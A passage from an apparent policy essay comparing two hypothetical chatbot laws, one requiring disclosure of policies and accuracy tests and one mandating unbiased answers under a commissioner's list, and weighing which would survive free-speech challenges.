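3. A company that advertises its chatbot as accurate, honest or neutral must publish the results of the tests on which it bases the claim, or state that it has none.
4. A court may fine a company that knowingly publishes false information under this law. The law creates no liability for a chatbot's answers.

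The second would probably fail in all three:

1. A chatbot must answer truthfully and without ideological bias.
2. The Information Commissioner may list false or misleading claims, and companies must block each one within 24 hours.
3. A company whose chatbot puts any aim ahead of accuracy must say so at the start of every answer.
4. The Commissioner may fine a company for each answer that breaks this law.

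The first clause of the surviving rule covers existing documents. It does not mention politics or misinformation, so it avoids the categories that caused AB 587 to fail. Its weakness is that a company may stop writing its policies down. The first clause of the failing rule regulates the answers themselves, and a developer could not tell whether to mention racial gaps when a user asks about poverty.

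Clause 2 of the surviving rule addresses xAI's complaint about trade secrets and helps show that the law requires no more than necessary. Clause 2 of the failing rule has the same defects as India's fact-check unit and France's Avia law. It lets an official decide what is false and requires the company to act before a judge has heard the case.

The third clause of each rule may embarrass a company. But "we have no tests" is a fact, and a company can avoid saying it by dropping the advertisement. The failing rule would make a company admit to a bias that it may sincerely deny, and repeating that admission in every answer would be a heavy burden.

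The surviving rule's fourth clause requires a court to find that the company lied about its own documents. The failing rule lets the Commissioner who wrote the list impose fines, even for honest mistakes. Having a court impose the fines would make the procedure fairer, but the judge would still have to apply the Commissioner's list and decide what "ideological bias" means.
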